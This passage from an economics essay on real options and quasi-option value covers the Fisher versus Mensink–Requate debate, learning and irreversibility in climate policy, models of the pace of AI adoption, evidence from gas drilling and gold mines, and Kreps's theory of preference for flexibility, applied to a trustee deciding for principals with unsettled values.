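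An agent who holds resources for other people therefore needs a good estimate of the cost of delay. With a volatility of 20%, an agent who believes that δ is 2% will wait until a project is worth 3.4 times its cost. If δ is really 8%, the agent should have invested when the project was worth 1.4 times its cost.

Part of the threshold may not come from uncertainty. If r is 4% and δ is 2%, the project's value grows by 2% a year, and the firm should wait until it is worth twice its cost even if σ is zero. By waiting, the firm earns 4% a year on the unspent money and gives up income equal to only 2% of the project's value.

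McDonald and Siegel find that a higher interest rate r lowers the threshold, while Pindyck finds that it raises the threshold, because they hold different things fixed. Suppose r rises from 4% to 8% and σ is 20%. If δ stays at 4%, as Pindyck assumes, the threshold rises from 2.0 to 2.8. If the growth rate of V stays at zero, as McDonald and Siegel assume, δ rises to 8% along with r, and the threshold falls to 1.6.

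McDonald and Siegel also consider a project that could suddenly become worthless, for example because somebody invents a better product. They show that the yearly chance of this has the same effect as adding that percentage to the interest rate while holding the growth rate fixed. With r at 4%, a 4% chance each year that the project becomes worthless also lowers the threshold from 2.0 to 1.6.

In the Everglades, the cost may change as well as the benefit, because people may come to value the park more or less. McDonald and Siegel show that the government should build the canal when the ratio of benefits to costs reaches a trigger that depends on how much the ratio fluctuates. If the values of the canal and the park tend to rise and fall together, the ratio is steadier and the government can act sooner.

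Many investors can also choose how much to commit. In Pindyck's 1986 model, a firm decides how much production capacity to buy when future demand is uncertain and it cannot resell the capacity. In his example, the firm's best choice is 1.5 units if it knows that demand will stay the same, but only 0.67 units if demand has a volatility of 20%. A firm that took account of the uncertainty but ignored the value of waiting would buy about 2.3 units. Uncertainty makes each unit worth more, because the firm can use it if demand rises and leave it idle if demand falls, but it adds even more to the value of the right to buy the unit later.

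The firm in this model adds capacity only when demand climbs above its previous peak, so it invests in bursts. When demand volatility is 20% or more, over half of the firm's market value comes from its options to expand rather than the capacity it already owns.

### Is this the same as quasi-option value?

Environmental and financial economists had both found a positive value in postponing an irreversible decision, which raised the question of whether the two values were the same. The financial measure is the Dixit–Pindyck option value, which is $86 for the widget factory. This is the difference between the value of being able to invest either now or later, after learning ($386), and the value of having to invest now or never ($300).

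Quasi-option value measures only what the firm gains by learning, given that it waits. If the firm waits and learns nothing, it will build next year anyway, which is worth $273 today. Quasi-option value is therefore $386 − $273, or about $114. The $273 is the simple option value, since a firm that could build neither now nor later would have nothing.

In a 1997 working paper, published in a journal in 2000, Fisher argued that Dixit–Pindyck option value and quasi-option value are formally equivalent. He thought this gave environmental economists a "license" to use the large body of results on financial options. In his proof, he took the Dixit–Pindyck definition, replaced the returns on a factory with the benefits of developing land, and subtracted one maximum from another, which left only the formula for quasi-option value.

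The widget example shows the problem with the subtraction. In Fisher's version, the value with learning is the larger of $300 (building now) and $386 (waiting), and the value without learning is the larger of $300 (building now) and $273 (waiting). The difference is $386 − $300 = $86. Fisher's algebra gives $386 − $273 = $114 because it assumes that the firm waits in both cases, but a firm that expected to learn nothing would build now.

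Mensink and Requate pointed out flaws in the proof in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (2003, published in a journal in 2005). They split the Dixit–Pindyck value into the quasi-option value and a "postponement value", which is what the firm gains or loses by waiting if it learns nothing. For the widget factory, the postponement value is $273 − $300, or about −$27, and adding this to the quasi-option value of $114 gives a Dixit–Pindyck value of $86. The postponement value can be negative because it includes the cost of delay. Fisher published a one-page reply in 2005. According to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), he conceded there that the two values are equal only in special cases.

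According to *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* (Aslaksen and Synnestvedt, 2004), Fisher overlooked the case in which someone who expects to learn nothing would invest now, where the two option values differ. Mensink and Requate overlooked the case in which that person would wait, where the two can be equal, but only if waiting without learning is worth no more than never investing.

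Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, gave the exact relation for all cases. In a compact form,

Dixit–Pindyck value = max{0, quasi-option value + simple option value − max{NPV, 0}}.

Varying the cost of the widget factory illustrates all the possibilities. The figures are in dollars, and some sums are off by one because of rounding.

| Cost | NPV | Quasi-option value | Simple option value | Dixit–Pindyck value | Best choice |
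|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 500 | 23 | 455 | 0 | Build now |
| 800 | 300 | 114 | 273 | 86 | Wait |
| 1,000 | 100 | 205 | 91 | 195 | Wait |
| 1,100 | 0 | 250 | 0 | 250 | Wait |
| 1,200 | −100 | 205 | 0 | 205 | Wait |

If the factory costs $1,100 or more, it is not worth building without new information, so the two measures are equal because both include only the gain from learning. At lower costs, the factory is already worth building, and the measures differ because the Dixit–Pindyck value deducts what the firm could get by building now. At $600, the firm should build now, even though learning would be worth $23 to it if it waited.

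Either measure leads to the right decision if used correctly. Traeger's rule, as with the marsh, is to act now only if the NPV exceeds the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value. At a cost of $800, the NPV of $300 is less than that sum, $386. At $600, the NPV of $500 exceeds the sum, $477. Alternatively, the firm should wait if the Dixit–Pindyck value is positive and follow the ordinary rule if it is zero.

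Quasi-option value can mislead when used alone, as it would have in the marsh example. The 2015 paper adds that quasi-option value does not depend on what a project would earn immediately. If the firm could sell its first widget for $200 instead of $100, the NPV would rise to $400 and the firm should build now, but the quasi-option value would still be $114. The paper recommends using only the Dixit–Pindyck value.

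The same paper describes quasi-option value in financial terms, as the value of the right to buy the factory next year at its cost or the right to sell it at that price, whichever is smaller. When the factory costs $800, the right to buy is worth $386 and the right to sell is worth $114. Below a cost of $1,100, the right to sell is worth less, and it pays off only if the price falls, so the quasi-option value depends only on bad news. Above that cost, the right to buy is worth less, and the quasi-option value depends on good news, because a firm that would otherwise never build gains only if the price rises. This helps to explain why Hanemann insisted that quasi-option value and Bernanke's concept are distinct.

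Traeger agrees that the Dixit–Pindyck value is the simpler guide to a decision but finds the other two more informative about the reasons for it. They separate what learning adds from what the firm would have anyway, so an agent holding resources for other people can check what the case for waiting relies on. At a cost of $800, the widget firm is right to wait only because it will see the new price before it decides.

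## Does the prospect of learning always favour keeping options open?

No, the prospect of learning can be a reason to act sooner if waiting also closes off options or if people can learn only by acting. In the marsh and widget examples, by contrast, one choice was final, the other left the decision open, and the news arrived whatever the decision maker did.

### When waiting is irreversible too

A government that lets sewage flow into a lake may lose options by doing nothing. The sewage feeds algae, the trout die off, and another fish may take their place, so the trout may never return even if the water clears. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) uses such lakes to reverse the usual example, in which acting closes off options. If the government controls the pollution now and later learns that the lake was in no danger, it can let the pollution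 resume. If it does nothing and the lake passes the point of no return, it cannot repair the damage by controlling pollution later.

Their analysis compares what the later news would be worth after each choice. The prospect of learning strengthens the case for whichever choice makes the news worth more. The news was worth 12 after preserving the marsh and nothing after draining it. For the lake, suppose that if the government does not act now, acting later will never be worthwhile. Fisher and Hanemann call this a critical period. News would then be worthless to a government that had done nothing, so the prospect of learning favors controlling the pollution now.

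If the damage becomes permanent only after a delay, a government that does nothing can still respond to some of the news, so news could be worth more either to that government or to one that has controlled the pollution. Fisher and Hanemann suspect that it is usually worth more to the one that has controlled the pollution, but they leave the question to case studies. The government also gives up an option by building a treatment plant, because the cost is sunk.

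### Epstein's condition

Many decisions are about how much to do, not whether to do it. Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) gives a condition for which way the prospect of learning should move such a choice.

Let x be the amount chosen today, such as the number of hectares of farmland to leave unpaved. Let J(x, π) be the best result the decision maker can expect later, given x and their beliefs π at that point. The condition concerns how ∂J/∂x, the later value of one more unit of x, varies with π.

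Better information spreads out a person's possible later beliefs without changing their average. Someone who now gives a hypothesis a 50% chance will stay at 50% if they learn nothing and move to 0% or 100% if they learn everything. The effect of learning therefore depends on whether one more unit is worth more, on average, when beliefs are spread out.

- If the graph of ∂J/∂x against beliefs is convex, so that it never bends downward, a person who expects better information should choose at least as much x today.
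- If the graph is concave, so that it never bends upward, they should choose no more x than they otherwise would.
- If it bends both ways, some kinds of information call for more x and other kinds call for less.

Epstein applies this to a planner who can turn farmland into highways but not highways back into farmland. Suppose one more hectare will turn out to be worth either $10,000 more or $10,000 less as farmland than as highway, with equal probability. If the planner learns nothing, keeping the hectare is worth nothing extra, because the average difference is zero. If the planner learns which it is, they can keep the hectare in the good case and pave it in the bad one, so keeping it today is worth $5,000 on average. The value of keeping a hectare is the larger of zero and its expected advantage as farmland. This is a convex function of the expected advantage, so a planner who expects to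 learn more paves no more land today, and usually less.

Epstein's example about saving can go the other way. Suppose a woman has $100 to spend over three years. Money she saves in the first year keeps its value until the second. Money she saves in the second year is equally likely to quadruple or shrink to a quarter by the third. She may learn which before she decides how much to spend in the second year.

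Money she spends is gone, while money she saves keeps her options open. Even so, Epstein shows that whether she saves more when she will learn more depends on how much she minds uneven spending. Suppose that spending c dollars in a year gives her a benefit of c^(1−α)/(1−α), or log c when α is 1. The higher α is, the more she prefers steady spending.

| α | First-year savings if she will learn nothing | First-year savings if she will learn the return |
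|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $71.9 | $73.8 |
| 1 | $66.7 | $66.7 |
| 2 | $71.1 | $70.3 |

The differences are small, but they have opposite signs. News will help her make better use of her savings, which is a reason to save more. It also means she can expect to be better off in later years with any given amount of savings, which is a reason to spend more now. If α is above 1, the second reason is stronger.

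α measures both her dislike of risk and her dislike of uneven spending. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, separated the two in simulations. When the saver was willing to shift spending between years, the prospect of learning never reduced her saving, however much she disliked risk. When she was unwilling, it could.

This example applies to the advice to accumulate first and decide later. A trustee who expects to learn how to use money better does not necessarily have a reason to save more of it, and may have a reason to spend more on the principals now if they need steady support.

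It can also be unclear which choice keeps more options open. Epstein describes a firm that must order machines now but can hire workers later, when it knows more about the price of its product. A firm that expects to learn orders fewer machines if workers can easily replace them, and more if workers cannot. Narain and colleagues argue that the firm is keeping its options open in both cases, because when workers are a poor substitute for machines, having many machines lets it choose from a wider range of output later. They conclude that learning favours flexibility more often than Epstein's results suggest, and that the remaining exceptions are special cases and probably unimportant in practice.

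### Climate policy

Climate policy tests that conclusion because paying for emissions controls and postponing them can both be irreversible. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied this tension. A government that expects to learn may want to emit less now in case the damage proves severe, or to spend less on emissions controls in case they prove unnecessary. Kolstad's results in a companion paper, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, suggest that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one.

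Learning can favor smaller early cuts even if no equipment is involved. Suppose a country emits 12 units of a gas in each of two periods if it makes no cuts. Cutting emissions by *a* units in one period costs *a*². The damage is either zero or 2*T*², with equal probability, where *T* is the total emitted over both periods.

If the country will learn nothing, it should emit 4 units in each period. If it will learn before the second period how harmful the gas is, it should emit 6 units in the first period, then 12 in the second if the gas is harmless and none if it is harmful. The country can emit more at first because it will be able to stop emitting if the gas proves harmful.

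Irreversibility does matter if the possible damage is greater, say 4T² instead of 2T². After bad news, the country would want to take gas back out of the air. If it could do so on the same terms, it should emit about 5.1 units in the first period. Because it cannot, it should emit only 4, which is still more than the 2.4 units it should emit if it expected to learn nothing.

In Epstein's farmland example, today's choice affects the future only by limiting what the planner can do later, whereas today's emissions also do harm directly by adding to the total. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem does not settle whether a government should cut more or less. They then added uncertainty and learning to an existing numerical model of warming and found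 that, for most parameter values, a government should cut emissions less now if it expects better information than if it does not.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked when the prospect of learning favours cutting consumption early. In their model, people consume something that may prove toxic, and the harm depends on their total consumption. Better information will let people match their later consumption to the danger, which is a reason to postpone cuts ("learn then act"). But because they will respond to the news, they will also bear more risk, and cautious people prepare for a riskier future by cutting early ("act then learn").

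Two properties of the utility function v determine which effect is stronger. Absolute risk aversion, −v″/v′, measures how much people dislike a risk. Prudence, −v‴/v″, measures how strongly a future risk makes them save. Gollier and colleagues find that learning leads to earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. For the utility function in the savings example, risk aversion is α/c and prudence is (α + 1)/c, so the condition holds only if α is below 1.

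Gollier and colleagues use this result to examine the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious and irreversible environmental damage. They find that scientific uncertainty justifies immediate cuts only under certain conditions, which they call quite restrictive but plausible. The result is basically the same whether or not people can reverse the accumulation.

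The answer can also depend on how large the uncertainty is. In a model that includes both irreversibilities, Saphores and Carr found no simple rule when uncertainty about the environment was small, because the two irreversibilities favour opposite choices. When the uncertainty was large enough, it was best to cut emissions immediately.

Ulph and Ulph's numerical results suggest that the exceptions matter, at least for climate. But all these results are about whether the prospect of learning should raise or lower early emissions cuts, not whether governments should make any. In the example with damage of up to 2T², a country that expects to learn should still halve its emissions immediately.

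### When people can learn only by acting

Most of the models so far assume that information arrives whether or not anyone acts. In 1984, Freeman and, separately, Jon Miller and Frank Lad pointed out that acting can produce information, so a small and partly reversible step may be worth taking for the information it provides. Fisher and Hanemann add that whether people learn more by acting or by waiting depends on what they are unsure about. If they are mainly unsure what would happen without pollution controls, they learn more by holding off, which weakens the case for controls. If they are mainly unsure what the controls would do, they learn more by introducing them.

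The same reasoning applies to climate. Van Wijnbergen and Willems (2012), in *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, argue that even climate skeptics should reduce emissions, because a government that cuts emissions and watches the climate may learn more about the causes of warming than it could by carrying on as before.

The widget factory example shows how much the source of the information can matter. Suppose the firm learns next year's price only if it is already selling widgets. It can build a tenth of the factory now for a tenth of the cost, and the rest next year if the price rises.

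| Plan | Factory costs $800 | Factory costs $1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Build the whole factory now | $300 | −$100 |
| Wait and learn nothing | $273 | $0 |
| Build a tenth now, then decide | $378 | $174 |
| Wait and learn the price anyway | $386 | $205 |

If a full-sized factory costs $800, the small factory has an NPV of $30 and leaves the firm with nine-tenths of an option worth $386, for a total of $378. If the firm will learn the price anyway, it should wait, because the whole option is worth more than that total. If it has to sell widgets to learn the price, it should build the small factory. This holds even if a full-sized factory costs $1,200. The small factory then loses $10 on average, but the firm might learn from it that a full-sized one is worth building.

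A small step is worthwhile in this example because the firm learns as much from building a tenth of a factory as from building a whole one. Many irreversible choices cannot be made on a small scale. Building a tenth of a dam in Hells Canyon, for example, would not have shown how the salmon would respond to a whole one. A trustee should therefore ask whether the principals can work out what they want by reflection or only by trying things, and whether they can try those things on a small scale.

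### Three models of adopting AI

Economists have used both kinds of learning to study how quickly to adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, and Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, consider a society that does not know whether AI will prove harmful. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, considers a single firm that does not know how good AI will become.

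| Model | How learning happens | Can adopters go back? | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Society learns as time passes, whether or not anyone adopts AI | Some cannot | Adopt gradually, starting where AI could do the least damage |
| Gans | The more widely society adopts AI, the likelier it is to detect harm | Gans considers both cases | Often adopt sooner in order to learn, but only in part if adoption is permanent |
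| Tewari | The firm sees next year's AI by waiting, and gains skill by running a pilot | The cost of full deployment is sunk | Run a pilot if the skill is valuable and a system installed now would be hard to upgrade |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, such as widespread disinformation or cyberattacks, after which some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. In their numerical example, people initially think there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and if it is, a disaster takes 20 years on average. If no disaster occurs, their estimate falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

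A sector should adopt the new technology when

this year's gain > μ × λ × η × the loss if the sector is stuck with it,

where μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly chance that it arrives if so, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that η is 50%, and that a disaster would cause yearly damage of one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8%, it should take almost 60.

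Faster progress slows adoption in this model because the damage grows with the technology's power and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Private firms would adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that a regulator could temporarily keep the technology out of the sectors where it could do the most harm.

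These results depend on the assumptions about reversibility and learning. If η were zero, every sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive than the old one, because it could switch back when a disaster struck. The model also assumes that learning does not depend on adoption, so nobody has a reason to adopt early to learn. Acemoglu and Lensman made the learning assumption mainly for simplicity, and they leave experiments in a few sectors to future work.

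Gans changes that assumption. In his model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out after the first period equals the share adopted, so full adoption is certain to reveal the harm. For comparison, he considers "lab learning", in which researchers may discover the harm without any adoption, much as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

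The next table applies his model to made-up figures. Full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, causes damage of 3 per period. The second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first, and a lab has a 50% chance of discovering any harm. The entries show the share of the economy that should adopt AI in the first period.

| How the planner learns | Can adoption be reversed? | 30% chance that AI is harmful | 35% chance that AI is harmful |
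|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Either | 100% | 0% |
| By adopting | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| By adopting | No | 59% | 46% |
| In a lab | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In a lab | No | 0% | 0% |

Without learning, the planner should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below a third. At 35%, full adoption has an expected loss of 0.05 in the first period. But it also gives a 65% chance of finding out that AI is safe and gaining 1 in the second period, which is worth about 0.59 today. If adoption is reversible, the planner should therefore adopt AI to learn about it. If adoption is permanent, the planner should adopt only partially, which gives a fair chance of detecting harm without making the whole economy depend on AI. The prospect of learning then makes a planner who would have adopted AI anyway more cautious, and one who would not have adopted it less cautious.

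How a society can learn about AI therefore matters as much as how dangerous it believes AI to be. Gans notes that advance testing is common for drugs and buildings, where test results usually hold in use. He thinks testing is less reliable when people change their behavior in response to the technology. For example, AI might at first make students' work harder to assess but later give them new ways to learn, and a short test would miss those benefits.

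Gans's case for adopting AI early also depends on the harm appearing soon and being limited. Adoption would teach the planner much less about harm that takes many years to appear, and the planner might mistake the lack of early harm for safety. If the harm were catastrophic, the damage would be too great to justify learning from experience. He is mostly concerned with less extreme harms, such as job losses and misinformation.

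This year, Tewari's firm can deploy AI fully, run a pilot, or wait. Its yearly gain from AI is its skill at using AI multiplied by the AI's quality. In Tewari's illustration, the firm's skill is 0.8 and the AI's quality is 1 today. Next year, the quality will be 1.8 on average but could be much higher or lower. Full deployment costs 2, which the firm cannot recover.

A firm that waits will usually find next year that AI is still not worth deploying. The firm's skill of 0.8 multiplied by AI's expected level of 1.8 is 1.44, which is less than the 2 needed to justify deployment. A pilot costs 0.12 and raises the firm's skill to 1.2. Since 1.2 × 1.8 = 2.16, deployment then becomes worthwhile even if AI improves only as much as expected. Allowing for the uncertainty, waiting is worth 0.014 and the pilot is worth 0.117.

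The value of deploying now depends on how much of next year's improvement the installed system can absorb without the firm paying to install it again. Deploying is worth −0.098 if the system absorbs 20% of the improvement and 0.358 if it absorbs 80%. It is worth more than the pilot if the share is above about 48%. Faster progress can therefore be a reason to postpone deployment. If the expected quality next year is 2.4 instead of 1.8, the value of the pilot rises by about 0.6, while the value of deploying a system that absorbs only 20% of the improvement rises by about 0.1.

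In Tewari's model, a pilot adds a known amount of skill but teaches the firm nothing about whether AI is worth adopting. The firm learns about next year's AI whether or not it runs a pilot. Tewari acknowledges that a real pilot might teach less than the firm hoped, or might show that the plan is not viable, but he leaves such cases out. He works for a firm that invests in AI companies. He chose the figures to illustrate the model, not to estimate actual returns.

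The pilot lets the firm build a useful skill while postponing the main commitment. In this example, it would be worth running at any cost up to about 0.22, but only because the skill remains useful when the technology changes. If the skill applied only to this year's AI, the firm would do better to wait. Similarly, a trustee who builds capacity before the principals have decided what they want should ask whether it will still be useful once they have.

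## Do firms and governments wait, and does waiting pay?

Firms generally delay irreversible investments longer when the future is harder to predict, and the evidence for this is strong, with some exceptions. They often wait less than option theory recommends, though the evidence on how close decision makers come to the best rule is mixed. The value of waiting seems large enough to change decisions about drilling for gas, but there is little evidence that it is large enough to change decisions about forests and rivers. Researchers know least about governments.

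### Does uncertainty delay investment?

Oil drilling is a good test because the cost of a well is sunk, the firm can usually choose when to drill, and financial markets show how much traders expect the oil price to move. Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, compared drilling in Texas with this expected volatility. Drilling responded to changes in volatility about as strongly as the theory prescribes. Expected volatility explained firms' decisions better than past price volatility did, which suggests that firms were looking ahead. Kellogg also found that ignoring changes in volatility would cost a firm a significant amount.

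Dossani and Elder (2024), in *Uncertainty and investment*, used weekly counts of rigs drilling for oil in the United States since 2012. Weekly figures let them isolate the effect of uncertainty with weaker assumptions than monthly figures require. They too found that greater uncertainty about the oil price significantly reduced drilling.

Uncertainty also seems to make manufacturing firms respond less to changes in demand. In *Uncertainty and Investment Dynamics*, Bloom, Bond and van Reenen (2007) found that moving from the lower to the upper quartile of uncertainty in a panel of these firms typically halved the first-year response of investment to a change in demand. Uncertainty makes firms more cautious about both expanding and cutting back, so it does not simply lower investment.

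Closing and reopening a gold mine both cost money, so an owner may keep a losing mine open in case the price recovers, and may keep a closed mine shut after the price has recovered. Economists call this hysteresis. *When are real options exercised?* (Moel and Tufano 1999, published in a journal in 2002) tracked 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997. As the gold price fell from about $470 an ounce to $330 between 1988 and 1993, the share of mines closed for economic reasons rose from 4% to 16%. The price then recovered until late 1995, but few mines reopened. Over the decade, owners closed mines for economic reasons 86 times and reopened them for economic reasons only 10 times.

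Moel and Tufano estimate that an average mine that was open one year had a 91.5% chance of being open the next, while a closed one had a 16% chance. As predicted, open mines were more likely to stay open when volatility was higher, but the effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation raised the chance to 94%. For closed mines, the effect was not statistically significant. Using data up to 1996, their model correctly predicted 78% of the mine openings and closings in 1997, and it did substantially worse without volatility. This suggests that managers were not just reapplying the ordinary NPV rule each year, because that rule does not depend on volatility.

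Copper mining is an exception. Slade (2018) found that greater uncertainty encouraged investment in copper mines and lowered the price at which many of them went ahead. Long construction times could explain this. If a mine takes years to build, a firm that waits for a high price may finish too late to sell at it, while a firm that starts early can still stop if the price falls. More volatile prices would then make waiting more costly.

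### Do decision makers come near the best rule?

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a real firm invested at the right moment, because they don't know exactly what the firm expected. In a laboratory, researchers choose the odds and can calculate the best threshold for investing. In *Learning to wait*, Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009) gave people the chance to pay a fixed cost for an investment whose value moved at random and which could expire at any time. They varied the odds so that the best threshold was sometimes close to the cost and sometimes well above it.

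When the best threshold was close to the cost, people on average invested at nearly the right value. When it was higher, they invested too early, although they waited longer in the versions where they should have. They improved with practice and were approaching the best threshold by the last 20 rounds.

Gas companies also seem to drill somewhat early. Décaire, Gilje and Taillard (2019), in *Real Option Exercise*, studied 2,853 places in Oklahoma where a company had one shale gas well and could add more at any time while that well was producing, often for 20 years or longer. Companies used 680 of these rights between 2005 and 2016. They calculated the threshold for each well with the formula β/(β − 1) × I, using market data on the expected gas price and its volatility. On average, companies drilled when a well was worth $6.66 million, below the average threshold of $7.08 million, and most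 of the wells were below their own threshold.

Some of these companies may have known more than the calculation assumed. When a neighboring company drills, it has to disclose how deep it went and which fracking methods it used, and its decision to drill may also be a sign of good rock. Décaire and colleagues found that companies were more likely to drill after a neighbor had, especially if the neighbor was experienced. Where neighbors had already drilled, 57% of wells looked premature when the calculation assumed the company knew only the results of its own first well, and 44% when it also allowed for what the neighbors' drilling revealed.

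The $0.42 million gap between the two averages doesn't measure what a company lost by drilling early, because the company also received its profit sooner. Since the average well cost about $4.74 million, a threshold of $7.08 million implies a β of about 3. The table uses this cost and β in the formula for valuing a trigger, for a well that is currently worth exactly what it costs.

| Plan | Value of the plan today |
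|---|---|
| Drill at once | $0 |
| Drill when the well is worth $6.66 million | $686,000 |
| Drill when the well is worth $7.08 million | $695,000 |

A company that waited until the well was worth $6.66 million would therefore get almost 99% of the value of the best plan. Companies gain a lot by waiting a reasonable time, but little more by finding the exact threshold. They lost more on wells they drilled far below the threshold, which an average does not show.

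Owners may also delay for reasons outside the theory. Moel and Tufano found that the decision to close a gold mine depended partly on the rest of the owner's business. For a typical mine that was open the year before, their model gives a 65% chance of staying open if the owner has several mines and a 37% chance if it has only one. Owners were also more likely to keep a mine open if their other mines had low costs. These factors would not matter if owners judged each mine only by its own prospects. Moel and Tufano suggest that managers dislike closing mines and laying people off, and that profits from elsewhere let them delay closures.

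### Is the value of waiting large enough to change decisions?

Under the ordinary rule, a company should drill any of the gas wells worth more than $4.74 million. Under the option rule, it should wait until the well is worth about 1.5 times that. In practice, companies drilled when a well was worth about 1.4 times its cost, which is much closer to the option rule.

Estimates for nature are harder to find and rest on weaker data. In Fisher and Hanemann's wild corn example, the quasi-option value was $0.328 billion, about a tenth of the expected future benefits of developing the land and 43% of the expected future benefits of preserving it. Their probabilities were illustrative, so the next table shows the quasi-option value, in billions of dollars, when their calculation is repeated with different assumptions.

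| Chance that preservation brings any benefit | Development worth up to $7 billion | Development worth up to $3.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.93 |

The largest figure is six times the smallest, and a planner in the 1970s could hardly have ruled out either. When development is worth less, new information is more likely to change the decision, so quasi-option value is higher. Fisher and Hanemann did not estimate the immediate benefits of developing the land, so their example also cannot show whether the option value would have changed the decision.

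They also warn that asking planners to value better information may not produce a single figure, because planners might demand more money to go without it than they would pay to get it.

Governments may ignore the value of waiting. Livermore (2013) argues that when the U.S. government leases offshore areas to oil companies, neither its cost-benefit analysis nor its auction system accounts for real option value, so the public gets less from the leases than it could and the government's decisions are open to challenge in court. He does not measure how much the public would gain if the government waited.

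### Can anyone trust a computed threshold?

A single computed threshold deserves little trust, because small changes in the assumptions can move it a long way. In an earlier draft of *Real Option Exercise*, Décaire, Gilje and Taillard (2017) studied 306 gas wells in one shale field and estimated that companies drilled when the NPV was 52% below the level at which they should have. Other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 32.5% to 76.2%. The 2019 version covers more fields and finds an average gap of only about 18%. Both versions conclude that companies drilled too early.

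The choice of model can matter even more. In the 2019 version, Décaire and colleagues also tried a form of Kellogg's model, which allows volatility and drilling costs to change over time. Even with the lowest volatility in their data, this model implied that companies should not drill at gas prices much below $10 per thousand cubic feet, however productive the well. The average price was $4.56, and companies drilled most of their wells at prices where the model implied they should not. Décaire and colleagues concluded that the model did not give reasonable thresholds at those prices.

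Most researchers do not check their thresholds thoroughly. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026) reviews 131 journal articles in which researchers tested how their results depended on their assumptions. In 66% of them, the researchers changed one input at a time. Only four articles used global methods, which vary all the inputs together across their whole ranges. In two-thirds, the researchers tested between two and five inputs. The field as a whole is probably less careful, because the review covers only articles that mention sensitivity analysis in the title, abstract or keywords, and most articles on real options do not.

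Changing one input at a time can hide how uncertain a threshold is. In the earlier table of thresholds, for example, doubling the volatility from 20% to 40% raises the threshold from 2.0 to 3.7 times the cost, and halving the cost of delay from 4% to 2% raises it from 2.0 to 3.4. Making both changes raises it to 6.7, well above the 5.1 or so that an analyst might expect from adding the separate increases.

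Kozlova and Yeomans recommend that researchers use global methods as standard. These methods would show which assumptions matter most and how they interact, but not which are correct. They also note that most of the articles they reviewed consider only one kind of flexibility, the option to postpone an investment. An owner who could also build in stages or change the design might need a different rule.

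### Choices made once, with no price history

Much of this evidence applies poorly to a trustee who must make a single decision about what other people will turn out to want. Gas companies can look up traders' expected price and their uncertainty about it, while the trustee must guess both the volatility and how much delay would lose. A trustee who guessed wrong could miss the best threshold by far more than the gas companies did, and the loss would then no longer be small.

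The trustee also can't learn from neighbors the way a gas company learns something about its own rock when someone else drills next door. Other trustees may face similar choices, but their principals' wishes may be poor evidence of what this trustee's principals want.

Someone who makes an irreversible choice only once also gets no practice. People in the laboratory invested too early at first and improved over many rounds, in which they could see what happened next and try again. If the trustee resembles those beginners, they are likely to act too early in the cases where waiting is worth most.

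Some of the evidence is still useful without a price history. A trustee does not need an exact threshold to see that a choice that barely passes the ordinary test is a poor one to rush. It is also easier to estimate roughly how the expected mistake compares with the cost of delay, which is Bernanke's test, than to calculate a threshold. The evidence from gold mines suggests that the trustee should also ask whether they are waiting to learn something or only putting off a decision they dislike.

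## What changes when the uncertainty is about what people will want?

Unlike a firm that wants profit, a trustee whose principals have not worked out their final values is unsure of the goal itself. Keeping options open is still worthwhile if it doesn't require giving anything up. If it does, the trustee has to compare values that may have no common scale. Keeping options open can also backfire if some of the options are tempting, and waiting gains nothing if the principals' wants change without them learning anything.

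The economist Tjalling Koopmans (1962) asked in *On Flexibility of Future Preference* how to plan for preferences that may change. In a discussion at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, he described a planner who gives up some satisfaction now to have more choices later. The planner might build equipment that can make many different goods, even though specialized equipment would be cheaper if everyone already knew which goods people would want. Koopmans thought the idea was important for long-range planning but hard to put into mathematics, and said his own attempts had not gone far.

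### Choosing among menus

The mathematics came from Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. In his theory, a person first chooses a menu, which is a set of options, and later picks one item from it. She might choose a restaurant today for a dinner several months away, without knowing what she will feel like eating. Kreps assumes that she can rank all possible menus consistently and that her ranking meets two conditions:

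- A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it.
- If adding an item to a menu makes it no better, then adding that item to a larger menu that contains the first one makes no difference either.

Kreps proved that anyone whose ranking meets these conditions chooses as if she had a list of possible future tastes and valued each menu x by the formula

V(x) = Σₛ max U(b, s), taking the maximum over the items b on the menu,

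where s is a possible taste and U(b, s) is what item b would be worth to her if she had that taste. She finds the best item on the menu for each taste and adds up the results. An AI agent that was unsure of its goal could use the same formula, with possible goals in place of tastes.

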